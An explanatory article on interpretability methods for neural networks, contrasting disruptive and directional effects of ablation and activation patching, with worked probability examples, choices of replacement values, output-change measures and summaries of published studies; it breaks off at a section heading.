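# Disruptive and directional effects of interventions on neural network components

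## What it means to intervene on a component, and two ways the output can change

To intervene on a neural network, researchers run it on an input, overwrite the activity of one component during the computation, and compare the output with that of an unmodified run. A component is any part of the network whose activity researchers can change separately, from a single neuron to the output of a whole layer. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use interventions because reading through a large network's billions of learned numbers reveals very little about which part does what.

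An intervention on a component can change the output in two ways. A disruptive effect only weakens the original answer, as breaking any working part would. A directional effect shifts the output towards a particular other answer, the one that the replacement activity should produce. The two are easy to confuse because the original answer loses probability in both cases.

### One prompt, one forward pass

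A competent language model completes the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". It first splits the text into units called tokens, which are often smaller than words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers.

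At each layer and each token position the network adds two contributions to the vector already there. In the notation of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the vector *h* after layer *l* is

*h*(*l*) = *h*(*l* − 1) + *a*(*l*) + *m*(*l*)

where *a* comes from attention and *m* from a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Attention moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads working side by side, and each head calculates how strongly a position should draw on itself and on each earlier position, then brings over a weighted mix of what it finds there. In the example, heads at the final word "of" can fetch what earlier layers worked out at "Colosseum". The MLP works on one position at a time. Its neurons each add up their inputs, using learned weights, and turn the sum into a single number.

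An activation is any number or vector that the network computes between its input and its output. Activations depend on the prompt, unlike the weights, which are the same for every prompt.

After the last layer the network turns the vector at the final position into one raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the logits *z* into probabilities:

*p*(*i*) = exp(*z*(*i*)) / Σ exp(*z*(*j*))

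If there were only three possible answers, with logits of 2.08, 0 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, since exp(2.08) is about 8. A forward pass is a single run of the model from prompt to probabilities. Each further token needs another pass, which is one reason experimenters like questions with a one-word answer.

### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation is the simpler intervention. The researcher runs the prompt once and notes the answer, then runs it again with the component's activity replaced by a value meant to carry no information about the input, such as zero or an average. If "Rome" becomes much less probable, the answer depended on that component's activity.

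Activation patching takes the replacement from a second prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three forward passes, which for the Colosseum prompt look like this:

1. **Recipient run.** The network processes "The Colosseum is in the city of", and the researcher records the probabilities of "Rome" and other cities.
2. **Donor run.** The network processes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and the researcher stores the activity of the chosen component.
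3. **Patched run.** The network processes the Colosseum prompt again. When the calculation reaches the component, the stored activity from the donor run overwrites the component's own. Everything earlier stays as it was in the recipient run, and everything later follows from the altered value.

In a demonstration by Lincroft and colleagues, the component is the vector at layer 20, and the stored activity comes from the word "Tower". The patched run outputs "Paris".

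Ablation and patching are mathematically the same operation. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, define a hard intervention as one that replaces the rule for computing a variable with a constant and leaves the other rules alone. Ablation and patching differ in where the constant comes from, which changes the question an experiment can answer. The activations on the Colosseum prompt hold several kinds of information: that the sentence is English, that it concerns this landmark, and that it states a fact about a location. Ablation may remove any of this information, while a patch changes only what differs between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* explains this with a set of alternative donor prompts. A prompt about the Louvre changes the landmark and keeps the language, an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt does the reverse, and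 replacing "city" with "country" changes which fact about the landmark completes the prompt.

The field's terminology is inconsistent. Patching is also called interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis, and the names for the runs vary too. Zhang and Nanda call the donor run "clean" and the recipient run "corrupted". Lincroft and colleagues call the donor prompt the "source", but *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026), a study of the steps a small transformer takes to reach its answers, uses "source" for the recipient.

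### Where the methods came from

Ablation descends from the lesion study. Neurologists have long inferred what a brain region does from what patients lose when injury destroys it, and Paul Broca's work in the 1860s on patients who had lost their speech is the classic case. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) applies this method to networks by setting entries in weight matrices to zero and comparing the resulting text. A lesion shows what stops working, but it shows much less about what the damaged region contributed while it was intact.

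Patching comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. In the standard example, a drug affects patients' recovery directly, but it also affects recovery indirectly by giving them headaches, which lead them to take aspirin. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treated neurons and attention heads as intermediate steps. After one of their prompts, "The nurse said that", the language model GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1.

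To find the indirect effect of a neuron, they kept the nurse sentence as the recipient, set the neuron to the value it had taken on the "man" sentence, and measured the proportional change in the ratio. They did the same with the weights inside attention heads on a related set of sentences. On those sentences, patching 10 of the 144 heads in the smallest standard GPT-2 had as much effect as patching all of them.

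Their measure compares two answers, though, so it can rise even when the patch carries nothing over from "man". A patch that only erased the word "nurse" and left "he" and "she" equally likely would raise the ratio from 0.14 to 1, a sevenfold increase.

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) introduced the interchange intervention in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. They used a version of the language model BERT that predicted whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word, such as "plants" and "flowers". A simple algorithm can solve this task by working out which word is more general and reversing the answer if the sentence contains "not". If some vector in BERT stored the relation between the words, copying that vector from one example into another should reverse the answer when the relations differ and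 leave it unchanged when they match.

The researchers therefore had a prediction for every pair of examples before the experiment, including pairs for which the output should not change. Indiscriminate damage would change the output in some of those cases too. After about 7 million interchanges at one location, the researchers found four groups of examples within which the network behaved as the algorithm predicted. They claimed only a partial match because the largest group contained 98 of the 2,678 examples.

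Meng and colleagues made the approach widely known with causal tracing. In their example, the prompt was "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the answer was "Seattle". For the recipient run, they added random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" to obscure the subject. The donor run used the same prompt without noise. They then copied single vectors from the donor run into the noisy run to see which ones restored "Seattle". Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring one vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. General disturbance is unlikely to explain the return of "Seattle", which is one word among tens of thousands. But the noisy run has no definite answer of its own, so the experiment tests whether a patch can recover a lost answer, whereas the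 Colosseum patch tests whether one definite answer replaces another.

### Flattening, transfer and habit

Suppose a network can give only three answers, A (Rome), B (Paris) and C (Berlin). The Colosseum prompt is the recipient and the Eiffel Tower prompt is the donor. B is then the donor class, the answer the patched run should give if the component carries the information that differs between the two prompts. C is a distractor class, an available answer that is neither the recipient's nor the donor's. A researcher patches two different components, one at a time.

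| Run | A (Rome) | B (Paris) | C (Berlin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient run | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Donor run | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Flattening patch | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Transfer patch | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.10 |

Both patches lower the probability of A by 0.46. The flattening patch divides that 0.46 equally between B and C, which leaves the network close to guessing, so its effect is purely disruptive. B (Paris) rises from 0.10 to 0.33, but C (Berlin) rises just as much, even though the donor prompt had nothing to do with Berlin. Someone who looked only at B might wrongly report that the patch had pushed the network towards Paris. The transfer patch moves the whole 0.46 to B and leaves C unchanged, so its effect is directional.

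*Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) uses patching to study how attention brings hidden information together in a language model. Its null hypothesis is the flattening case, in which the patch destroys the computation and the model is equally likely to give any of the candidate answers.

The example needs C because with only A and B, B must gain whatever A loses, and damage looks exactly like transfer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, which studies models that listen to a recording and judge whether the speaker is cognitively healthy or impaired. In one model, Kimi-Audio, they switched off a small set of neurons that were active more often for healthy speakers. The model's verdict flipped to "impaired" for 88% of the healthy speakers it had judged correctly, compared with 16% when the researchers switched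 off random sets of the same size. This shows that these neurons have unusual influence over the decision. But "impaired" was the only alternative to "healthy", and Zhao and colleagues warn that with two classes, any set of neurons that moves the decision boundary will look specific to a class.

*Represented Is Not Computed* reports a clear directional effect. The experiment used pairs of problems that differed in one of three input quantities, and patched a single route by which that quantity reaches the output. Across three separately trained copies of the network, the share of outputs that exactly matched the recipient's answer fell to 25%, and the share that matched the donor's rose to 68%. About 7% matched neither, whereas a network reduced to guessing would have given many other answers. In two of the copies, the donor's answer appeared about 80% of the time, but in the third it appeared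 only 43% of the time, slightly less often than the recipient's own.

A third pattern can look like transfer. Some networks have a default answer that they produce whenever something disturbs them. If that answer is B, patching from the Eiffel Tower prompt might give (0.34, 0.56, 0.10), the same figures as the transfer patch. The researcher can check for this by patching from another donor, such as a prompt about the Brandenburg Gate, whose answer is Berlin (C). If the component carries the city, the 0.56 should move to Berlin. If the result is still (0.34, 0.56, 0.10), B is the default answer and the change of donor made no difference.

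Such habits appeared early in work on altered inputs. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes small fixed changes that make an image classifier mislabel almost any photograph they are added to. The wrong labels were mostly the same few "dominant labels", even though the procedure for finding the changes did not target any particular label. The paper suggests that these labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images, so an altered image tends to end up in one of them. Interventions on components can produce something similar. In examples from *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026), zeroing selected attention heads sometimes led a language model to repeat the answer of the worked example in its prompt. Although that wrong answer is specific, it would be a mistake to conclude that the heads had carried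 it.

### Mattering and carrying

A researcher who shows only that intervening on a head damages the output can claim that the head matters for the answer. The claim that the head carries the answer is stronger, because it implies which answer the model should give when the head's activity is replaced with its activity from a different input.

The weaker claim can easily be true of a head when the stronger one is false. For example, a head might contribute only the information that the next word in the Colosseum prompt should be a city. Zeroing that head could remove most of the probability of "Rome", but copying in its activity from the Eiffel Tower prompt would change nothing, because the next word there should also be a city.

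Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, on questions about adding and subtracting clock times. Zeroing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, making that answer roughly 6.5 times less likely, while the largest drop on any other type of question was 0.486. Information about the task could be read from the activity of the leading head, and restoring that activity at the prompt's positions repaired 82% of the damage.

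Quirke then copied the head's activity from an addition question into a subtraction question, which raised the log-probability of the donor's answer by 1.209. This is weak evidence of a directional effect, because a control donor that also asked for subtraction raised the same score by 1.338. Other candidate answers rose as well. Quirke concludes that the patch transferred the general context of a time question but not the instruction to add.

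## What the component's activity is replaced with

To intervene on a component, a researcher has to write some value into it, and the choice of value limits which effects the experiment can show. A component's activity on an input *x* has two parts:

activity(*x*) = average over many inputs + deviation on *x*

The component's average activity is the same for the Colosseum prompt and the Eiffel Tower prompt, so only the deviation from that average can distinguish them. Later layers may still depend on the average.

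| Replacement value | What it removes | What it inserts | Effect it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Average and deviation | A value the component may never normally take | Disruptive |
| Mean | Deviation | Nothing about any single input | Disruptive |
| Added noise | Part of the deviation | Random variation | Disruptive |
| Value from a random other input | Deviation | The deviation of an unrelated input | Disruptive, unless the researcher also tracks the other input's answer |
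| Optimised constant | Deviation | The fixed value that does the least damage | Disruptive |
| Value from a chosen donor | Whatever differs between the two inputs | The donor's version of it | Disruptive and directional |

Zeroing a component may happen to favour a particular answer, but the experimental design gives no basis for predicting which one. Such a prediction is possible only when the replacement activity comes from a donor.

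Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement can lower performance. It can delete information that later layers need, or insert false information, which they call spoofing. Spoofing may cause the network to treat the input as a different one, or the new value may conflict with the rest of the network's activity and produce a combination that never occurred in training.

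Their example is a classifier that relies on one component to tell two inputs apart and gives the right label a probability of 1. Deleting the component's information should give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. Inserting the component's value from the other input moves all the probability to the wrong label, so the loss is infinite.

Li and Janson want to measure how much a component matters, so they treat all spoofing as contamination. A researcher looking for a directional effect instead hopes that the network responds to the recipient as it would to the donor. Both want to avoid conflict between the new value and the rest of the network, but it can occur with any of the six replacements.

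### Zero, and components that hardly vary

Zero is a problematic replacement because it has no special meaning for most components. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) gives the example of a head that adds 100 to the network's running vector whatever the input is. The later layers were trained with that 100 in place, so zeroing the head gives them inputs unlike any in training. Performance can then collapse, even though the head's output contains no information about the prompt.

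Large language models contain extreme cases of this. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found at most four "massive activations" among the roughly 40,000 numbers in a LLaMA2-7B layer's output for a short sentence. The largest averaged 2,557 across 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 141, while the median magnitude was about 0.2. They always appeared in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

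The researchers set these four massive activations to zero at the layer where they first appear. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, went from 5.47 to infinity on Wikipedia articles. Its average accuracy on five sets of questions fell from 68.95% to 36.75%, roughly what guessing would give. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations had no effect. When the researchers instead set the massive activations to their averages, perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy was 68.94%. The model depends on these activations being large but makes almost no use of their small variations from text to text.

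Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain how a massive activation acts as a constant. Before each attention or MLP block, the model rescales every token's vector to a standard length. When one coordinate is enormous, it accounts for nearly all of the original length, so rescaling shrinks the other coordinates almost to nothing and the block receives nearly the same vector whatever the text. Zeroing the large coordinate removes that constant, and rescaling no longer shrinks the others. The study also found that changes to the architecture can suppress massive activations without making the model worse at predicting text.

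Zeroing massive activations damages some models far more than others. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated the intervention on a wider range of models. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 4.99 to about 26 million in Mistral-7B, but only from 4.91 to 5.28 in Falcon-2-11B and from 6.08 to 6.23 in Phi-4. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models zeroing would severely damage. Setting the activations to their means had almost no effect in any of the models.

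### The mean

Mean ablation keeps a component's average activity and removes the deviation from it, so it avoids the problem of the head that always adds 100. The average depends on which inputs the researcher averages over. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that the method deletes only information that varies across those inputs. An average over prompts about city landmarks would still contain the information that the answer is a city, while an average over all kinds of text would not.

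An average can also accidentally contain information about a single input. Li and Janson averaged activity separately at each token position, using prompts of different lengths. The last position of the longest prompt had only one value to average, so the "mean" there was that prompt's own activity. They fixed this by pooling the later positions.

Replacing a component's activity with zero or with its mean gives similar results when the mean is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared the two methods on tests of grammar in seven models. In the five models whose average activations were nearly zero, the drops in accuracy from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, whose averages are often well away from zero, the correlation was 0.541. The two methods often give similar results in practice. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability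 Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on school mathematics problems by 40.6 points with zeros and 36.3 with means, a difference well within the variation between samples.

In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that in networks trained to classify small photographs, setting units to their means did more damage than setting them to zero. Units in these networks output zero whenever their input is negative, so they probably output zero often and their mean value rarely. For example, a neuron that is usually at 0 and occasionally at 10 might have a mean of 2, a value it hardly ever takes. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) proposes using each neuron's most common value instead.

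### Noise and values from random inputs

Adding noise to a component's activity distorts it without fully erasing it, because the original value is still part of the sum. Using a similar set of facts, Li and Janson compared the noise that Meng and colleagues added to the subject's tokens with a fixed replacement for the same tokens. GPT-2 XL gave the right answer a probability of 30.6% on the intact prompts, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the fixed value, which suggests some information about the subject survived the noise.

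Noise can also make a network behave abnormally. Zhang and Nanda compared noise with swapping the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. When they patched MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, the largest effect was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped subjects. On some arithmetic problems in another model, however, the swaps gave the sharper peak.

In a smaller GPT-2, noise made one head appear to harm the answer, although earlier work had shown that it helps. The head normally detects that a name has occurred twice, but its usual attention pattern largely disappeared under noise, so the experiment measured a head that had stopped doing its normal job. Zhang and Nanda take this as tentative evidence that noise disrupts the mechanism under study, and they recommend swaps.

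Resampling replaces the component's activity with its activity on another, randomly chosen input. This avoids artificial values, but the new value may conflict with the rest of the network, which is still processing the original input. The new value also carries information about the other input. For example, a prompt about the Colosseum might receive a value from a prompt about Berlin in one run and from a prompt about Madrid in the next. Each value may push the network towards a different city, but if the researcher records only the fall in the network's preference for "Rome", these effects look like general damage. The researcher could use the same runs to test for directional effects by also recording the network's preference for the city that belongs to each random input.

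### The constant that does the least damage

Li and Janson's own method, optimal ablation, searches for the least harmful fixed value. If *M*(*x*) is the network's normal output, and *M*(*x*, *a*) its output with the component set to *a*, the method chooses

*a*\* = the value of *a* that minimises the average of *L*(*M*(*x*, *a*), *M*(*x*))

where *L* measures how far apart the two outputs are, and the average runs over the inputs for one task. In practice the researcher starts from the mean and adjusts it step by step with gradient descent, the procedure that also trains networks.

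No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average than the best constant, *a*\*. Zero and the mean are constants, so neither can do less damage than *a*\*. A random replacement draws a constant from a distribution, so its average damage is an average over constants that each do at least as much damage as *a*\*. All these methods remove the same information about the input, so Li and Janson attribute any damage beyond the minimum to spoofing.

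That extra damage was most of the total. They tested all 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks of the smallest GPT-2 on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should continue with "John". For the median component, the optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero, 17.7% as much as a value from a random input, and 33.0% as much as the mean. On this task, a ranking of components by zero ablation therefore mostly reflects how much setting each one to zero disrupts the rest of the network.

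The method has weaknesses. If a component always conveys strong, exact information, there may be no neutral value for it. The fitted constant might also let the network reach its answer by a route it does not normally use, which would make the method understate the component's role. Li and Janson think this is unlikely for complex tasks. Because the constant does not depend on the input, the method also cannot show what the component would have done with different information.

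### A value from a chosen donor

Li and Janson call donor patching a partial ablation because the donor's activity still contains whatever information the two prompts share. In their tests on GPT-2, the donor was the same sentence with different names. The ranking of components by donor patching correlated at 0.907 with the ranking by optimal ablation, compared with 0.590 for zero ablation. A donor that shares most of its words with the recipient causes less conflict, so less of the damage comes from unwanted spoofing.

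The choice of replacement also affects how well methods predict which components matter. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), several methods predicted the effects of donor patching well but the effects of setting activity to zero much less well.

### Twelve neurons that matter without carrying the answer

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) applied several replacement values to the same neurons. Yavuz was responding to a demonstration by Goodfire, an interpretability company, in which removing 18 neurons from the language model Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left "Scar" with a probability of 0.91. Yavuz used smaller models and groups of 12 neurons to examine how much such a result establishes.

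In Study 1, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, A and B. The score was the margin, the logit of the correct letter minus the logit of the other. Yavuz selected 12 neurons because zeroing them lowered the margin, then tried other replacements at the last token of the prompt.

| Intervention | Change in the margin |
|---|---|
| Zero in the 12 selected neurons | −27% |
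| Zero in 12 random neurons | 0% |
| Mean over other capital questions | 0% |
| Values from a question with the same correct letter | 0% |
| Values from a question with the other correct letter | +1% |

The selected neurons hardly vary from question to question. A typical neuron differed from its average on the other questions by 0.12, while its typical magnitude was 2.53. Copying in a value from another question therefore changes the neuron by about 5%, whereas zeroing it removes the whole signal. As with the massive activations, the model depends on the signal being present, and the experiment provides no evidence that the signal differs between Paris and Stockholm.

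The last row of the table tests for a directional effect. If the neurons had carried the choice of letter, values from a question with the answer B should have pushed the model towards B on a question with the answer A, but the margin barely moved. The neurons also cannot simply have been adding to one letter's logit, because a constant push towards A would help on some questions and hurt on others. More likely, later layers use the constant signal when they process information that does vary, though Yavuz did not trace how.

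This group of neurons had passed the checks that usually make such a result convincing, but a group carrying a signal that is always present and always needed would pass them too. Zeroing the group had a larger effect than zeroing the random neurons, a baseline discussed in the next section. It also lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions, and the group's effects carried over to rephrased questions.

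### Two effects on one plot

Study 2 used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to identify Simba, whom Yavuz calls the bridge, and then answer "Scar". The donor was a question about the first step alone, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", so the donor class was "Simba". Three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters could each answer 10 or 11 such questions well enough to be included.

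For each question, Yavuz selected the 12 neurons whose donor values most reduced the margin between the answer and the bridge. Patching them made the model prefer the bridge in 28 of the 32 cases, while patching random neurons never did. The full group was rarely necessary. On the *Lion King* question, 4, 8 and 7 neurons were enough in the three models. On many questions, two non-overlapping subsets could each change the answer, which suggests redundancy.

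A change in the margin can come from either answer's logit or from both, so Yavuz plotted the two logits separately. Each point is one question in one model. The horizontal axis shows the change in the original answer's logit, and the vertical axis shows the change in the logit of the bridge, which is the predicted answer. A point left of the origin means the original answer lost support, and a point above it means the bridge gained support.

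The invented patches from the first section would appear in clearly different places. If Berlin's logit stays fixed, the flattening patch lowers Rome's logit by 2.05 and leaves Paris's at zero, so its point lies directly to the left of the origin. The transfer patch lowers Rome's logit by 0.86 and raises Paris's by 1.72, so its point lies to the left of the origin and well above it.

| Median change in Study 2 | Original answer's logit | Bridge's logit |
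|---|---|---|
| Donor values | −3.7 | +4.1 |
| Zero | −5.4 | +2.7 |

Combining the medians gives a rough change in the margin of 7.8 for donor values and 8.1 for zeros. These changes are almost the same size, but in the plot, patching raised the bridge's logit more and zeroing lowered the original answer's logit more. In Qwen3-1.7B, the largest of the three models, zeroing raised the bridge's logit by a median of only 0.5.

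Yavuz selected a separate group of neurons for zeroing, so some of the difference may come from the neurons rather than the values written into them. A point on the plot can also rise without the predicted answer becoming more likely, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Detecting this requires a third answer, like Berlin in the example.

Zeroing also raised the bridge, even though a zero contains no information about Simba. The bridge is probably a default answer, since these models typically gave it when they failed a two-step question with no intervention, for example "Denmark" when asked for the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set. Zeroing made Qwen3-1.7B answer "Simba" too. Seeing "Simba" after a patch is therefore weaker evidence of transfer than it first seems.

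Yavuz measured the disruptive part of the patching effect by giving the same neurons values from an unrelated two-step question. These values could not contain the right bridge, yet they reduced the margin by 85% to 92% in the three models. The proper donor reduced it by 152% to 189%, where a reduction above 100% means that the bridge overtakes the answer. By these figures, about half of the effect required no information about the bridge, but this share is approximate because results varied widely between questions and the unrelated donor had two steps while the proper donor had one. Separating the two parts more exactly would require a matched donor that differs from the proper donor only in the identity of the bridge.

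## Measuring how much the output changes

The simplest way to score an intervention is to compare the patched run's output with the recipient's and report the size of the difference. This works for ablation as well as patching because it requires no donor answer or list of alternatives, but it does not show which answer became more likely.

### The common measures

Accuracy drop is the decrease in the share of prompts the network answers correctly. It detects a change only when the top answer changes. In the Colosseum example, the flattening patch leaves Rome at 0.34 and Paris and Berlin at 0.33 each, so accuracy does not fall even though the three answers are now almost equally likely.

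Other measures follow the original answer's probability, which falls by 0.46 in the example. Loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it rises by log(0.80/0.34), or 0.86 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, use a ratio. They copied vectors from runs in which a language model reasoned through a school mathematics problem step by step into runs that had to answer the same problem immediately. If *p* is the probability of the recipient's answer before the patch and *p*′ its probability afterwards, the patch effect is

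PE = (*p* − *p*′) / *p*′

If the answer's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.05, the patch effect (PE) is 17, because the drop of 0.85 is 17 times the remaining 0.05. The score grows without limit as the probability after patching, *p*′, approaches zero, so Mehrafarin and colleagues plot its logarithm. The rise in loss equals log(1 + PE), so the two measures rank individual patches in the same order.

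The remaining measures compare the whole output. If the recipient run gives answer *i* the probability *p*(*i*) and the patched run gives it *q*(*i*), then

- total variation = ½ Σ |*p*(*i*) − *q*(*i*)|
- Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence = Σ *p*(*i*) log(*p*(*i*)/*q*(*i*))
- Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence = the average of the KL divergences from *p* and from *q* to *m*, where *m* is the midpoint between the two outputs
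- top-*k* overlap = the share of the *k* most probable answers that the two runs have in common

Total variation is the amount of probability that has moved from some answers to others. KL weights each answer's log probability ratio by that answer's probability in the recipient run. For the transfer patch, the three terms are 0.80 × log(0.80/0.34), 0.10 × log(0.10/0.56) and 0.10 × log(0.10/0.10), which sum to 0.68 − 0.17 + 0 = 0.51 nats.

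KL depends on which output comes first. The same patch scores 0.67 when KL is measured from the patched output to the recipient's. KL also becomes infinite if the patched run gives zero probability to an answer that was possible in the recipient run. *IHDec* (2026), which measures the influence of parts of a prompt by removing them, prefers JS because it is symmetric and never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69).

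### The same size in opposite directions

The last column of this table shows a third invented patch, which has the transfer patch's probabilities for Paris and Berlin exchanged.

| Measure | Flattening (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) | Transfer (0.34, 0.56, 0.10) | Exchanged (0.34, 0.10, 0.56) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in Rome's probability | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Rise in loss | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Patch effect | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
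| Total variation | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| KL from the recipient | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| JS | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Rome still on top? | Yes | No | No |

The donor prompt was about the Eiffel Tower, so a shift to Berlin would be evidence against the claim that the component carries the city. But every measure has the same value for the exchanged patch as for the transfer patch. Each measure sums one term per answer, and the recipient run gave Paris and Berlin 0.10 each, so exchanging their patched probabilities only reorders the terms.

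If the recipient run had given one of the two cities a higher probability, KL and JS would differ between the two patches. They would be larger for the patch that moved probability to the city with the lower original probability, whether or not that city was the donor's answer. The gap between 0.45 and 0.51 does not identify a transfer either. KL is lowest when the other answers gain in proportion to their original probabilities, as they do under flattening, so a higher value means only that the gains were uneven.

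Adding a sign to the score helps a little. *Instruction Anchor* (2026) multiplies KL by +1 if the intervention made instruction-compliant answers more probable and by −1 if it made them less probable. A sign based on Paris's probability would be positive for the transfer patch and zero for the exchanged one, but it would also be positive for the flattening patch, which makes Paris more probable too. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) notes that plain KL can be high even when the output has moved away from both the recipient's and the donor's, which is a reason to include the donor's output in the score.

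### When size is enough

Measures of size suit experiments where researchers cannot define answer classes in advance. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) ablates attention heads while a model responds to open-ended prompts, and averages KL divergence over every token of the intact model's response. The intact and ablated models receive the same preceding text at each step, so an early difference in wording cannot inflate later scores.

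A model may also answer too few prompts correctly for accuracy to be informative. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained a model with 781 million parameters that passes information between layers along four parallel streams. Only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts passed their check that the model could answer correctly. They therefore patched one stream at one layer at a time and measured the KL divergence between the original and patched outputs. Two of the streams influenced the output more than the others, a comparison that does not require knowing which answer became more likely.

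A very small score can also rule out a directional effect. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most √(KL/2), and no answer's probability can change by more than the total variation. A KL of 0.02 therefore means that no answer's probability changed by more than 0.10. *NeuronGuard* (2026) uses the inequality to bound how far an ablation can move a model's output. It defines total variation without the factor of ½, so its values are twice those given here.

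### Five heads and a copying task

A fall of 0.4 nats could be large for one network and ordinary for another, so researchers compare it with the effect of other interventions. The usual baseline is the effect of intervening on an equal number of randomly chosen components. A stricter baseline chooses them from the same layers as the components being studied, since damage to an early layer can affect every layer after it.

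In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) applied both baselines to the smallest GPT-2. The task was to continue a repeated list of four words. After "river chair apple stone. river chair apple", for example, the right answer is "stone". Huang zeroed each of the 144 heads in turn on 100 prompts and selected the five whose removal most reduced the log-probability of the right answer. Huang then required the selected heads to show the same effect on 100 new prompts, because heads chosen for their high scores may have scored high partly by chance.

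| Heads zeroed, one at a time | Mean fall in log-probability (nats) | 5th to 95th percentile of 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Five selected heads | 0.412 | – |
| Five random heads | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Five random heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

A fall of 0.412 nats cuts the right answer's probability by about a third. None of the 1,000 random draws of either kind had an effect as large, so these heads matter for copying.

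Huang then measured the same heads on addition problems. The task-specific excess, the fall on copying minus the fall on addition, was 0.139 nats. Zeroing a selected head must therefore have caused a fall of about 0.273 nats on addition, two-thirds of the fall on copying. For random sets of heads, the excess ranged from −0.130 to 0.163, so 0.139 is within the range that chance produces. In a larger run with 500 prompts per task, the excess shrank to 0.056, and about 27% of random sets had an excess at least that large.

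Much of the effect may therefore be general disruption. However, the selected heads did pass the comparison in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, where their excess was 0.492, far above the random range of −0.159 to 0.222.

#### Zeroing the wrong numbers

Huang's study began with an error in existing code meant to zero one head at a time. Each of the 12 heads in a GPT-2 layer produces 64 numbers. The attention block joins these into a list of 768, multiplies the list by a weight matrix called the output projection, and adds the result to the network's running vector. Each number in the projection's output combines contributions from all 12 heads.

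The faulty code zeroed a block of 64 numbers after the projection. This removed part of every head's contribution and left most of the intended head's contribution in place. The correct intervention zeroes the head's 64 numbers before the projection.

Across the 144 heads, the effects from the two versions had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The faulty version still produces a ranking, and the mistake can't be detected from the scores alone. Huang therefore added automatic tests that check which numbers an intervention changes.

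#### Floors and ceilings

Accuracy would also have failed as a score for comparing copying with addition. GPT-2 answered none of the 200 addition problems correctly, so no ablation could lower its accuracy on them. Any head whose ablation damaged copying would have looked specific to copying, even if it was just as important for addition. Log-probability avoids this problem because the right sum still had a probability of about 0.06%, which could fall further.

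Copying had the opposite problem. The model was right 99.5% of the time, but the right word typically had a probability of only about 44%. That probability could fall by a third, to about 29%, without changing accuracy, as long as the word was still the most probable one.

### How many random draws?

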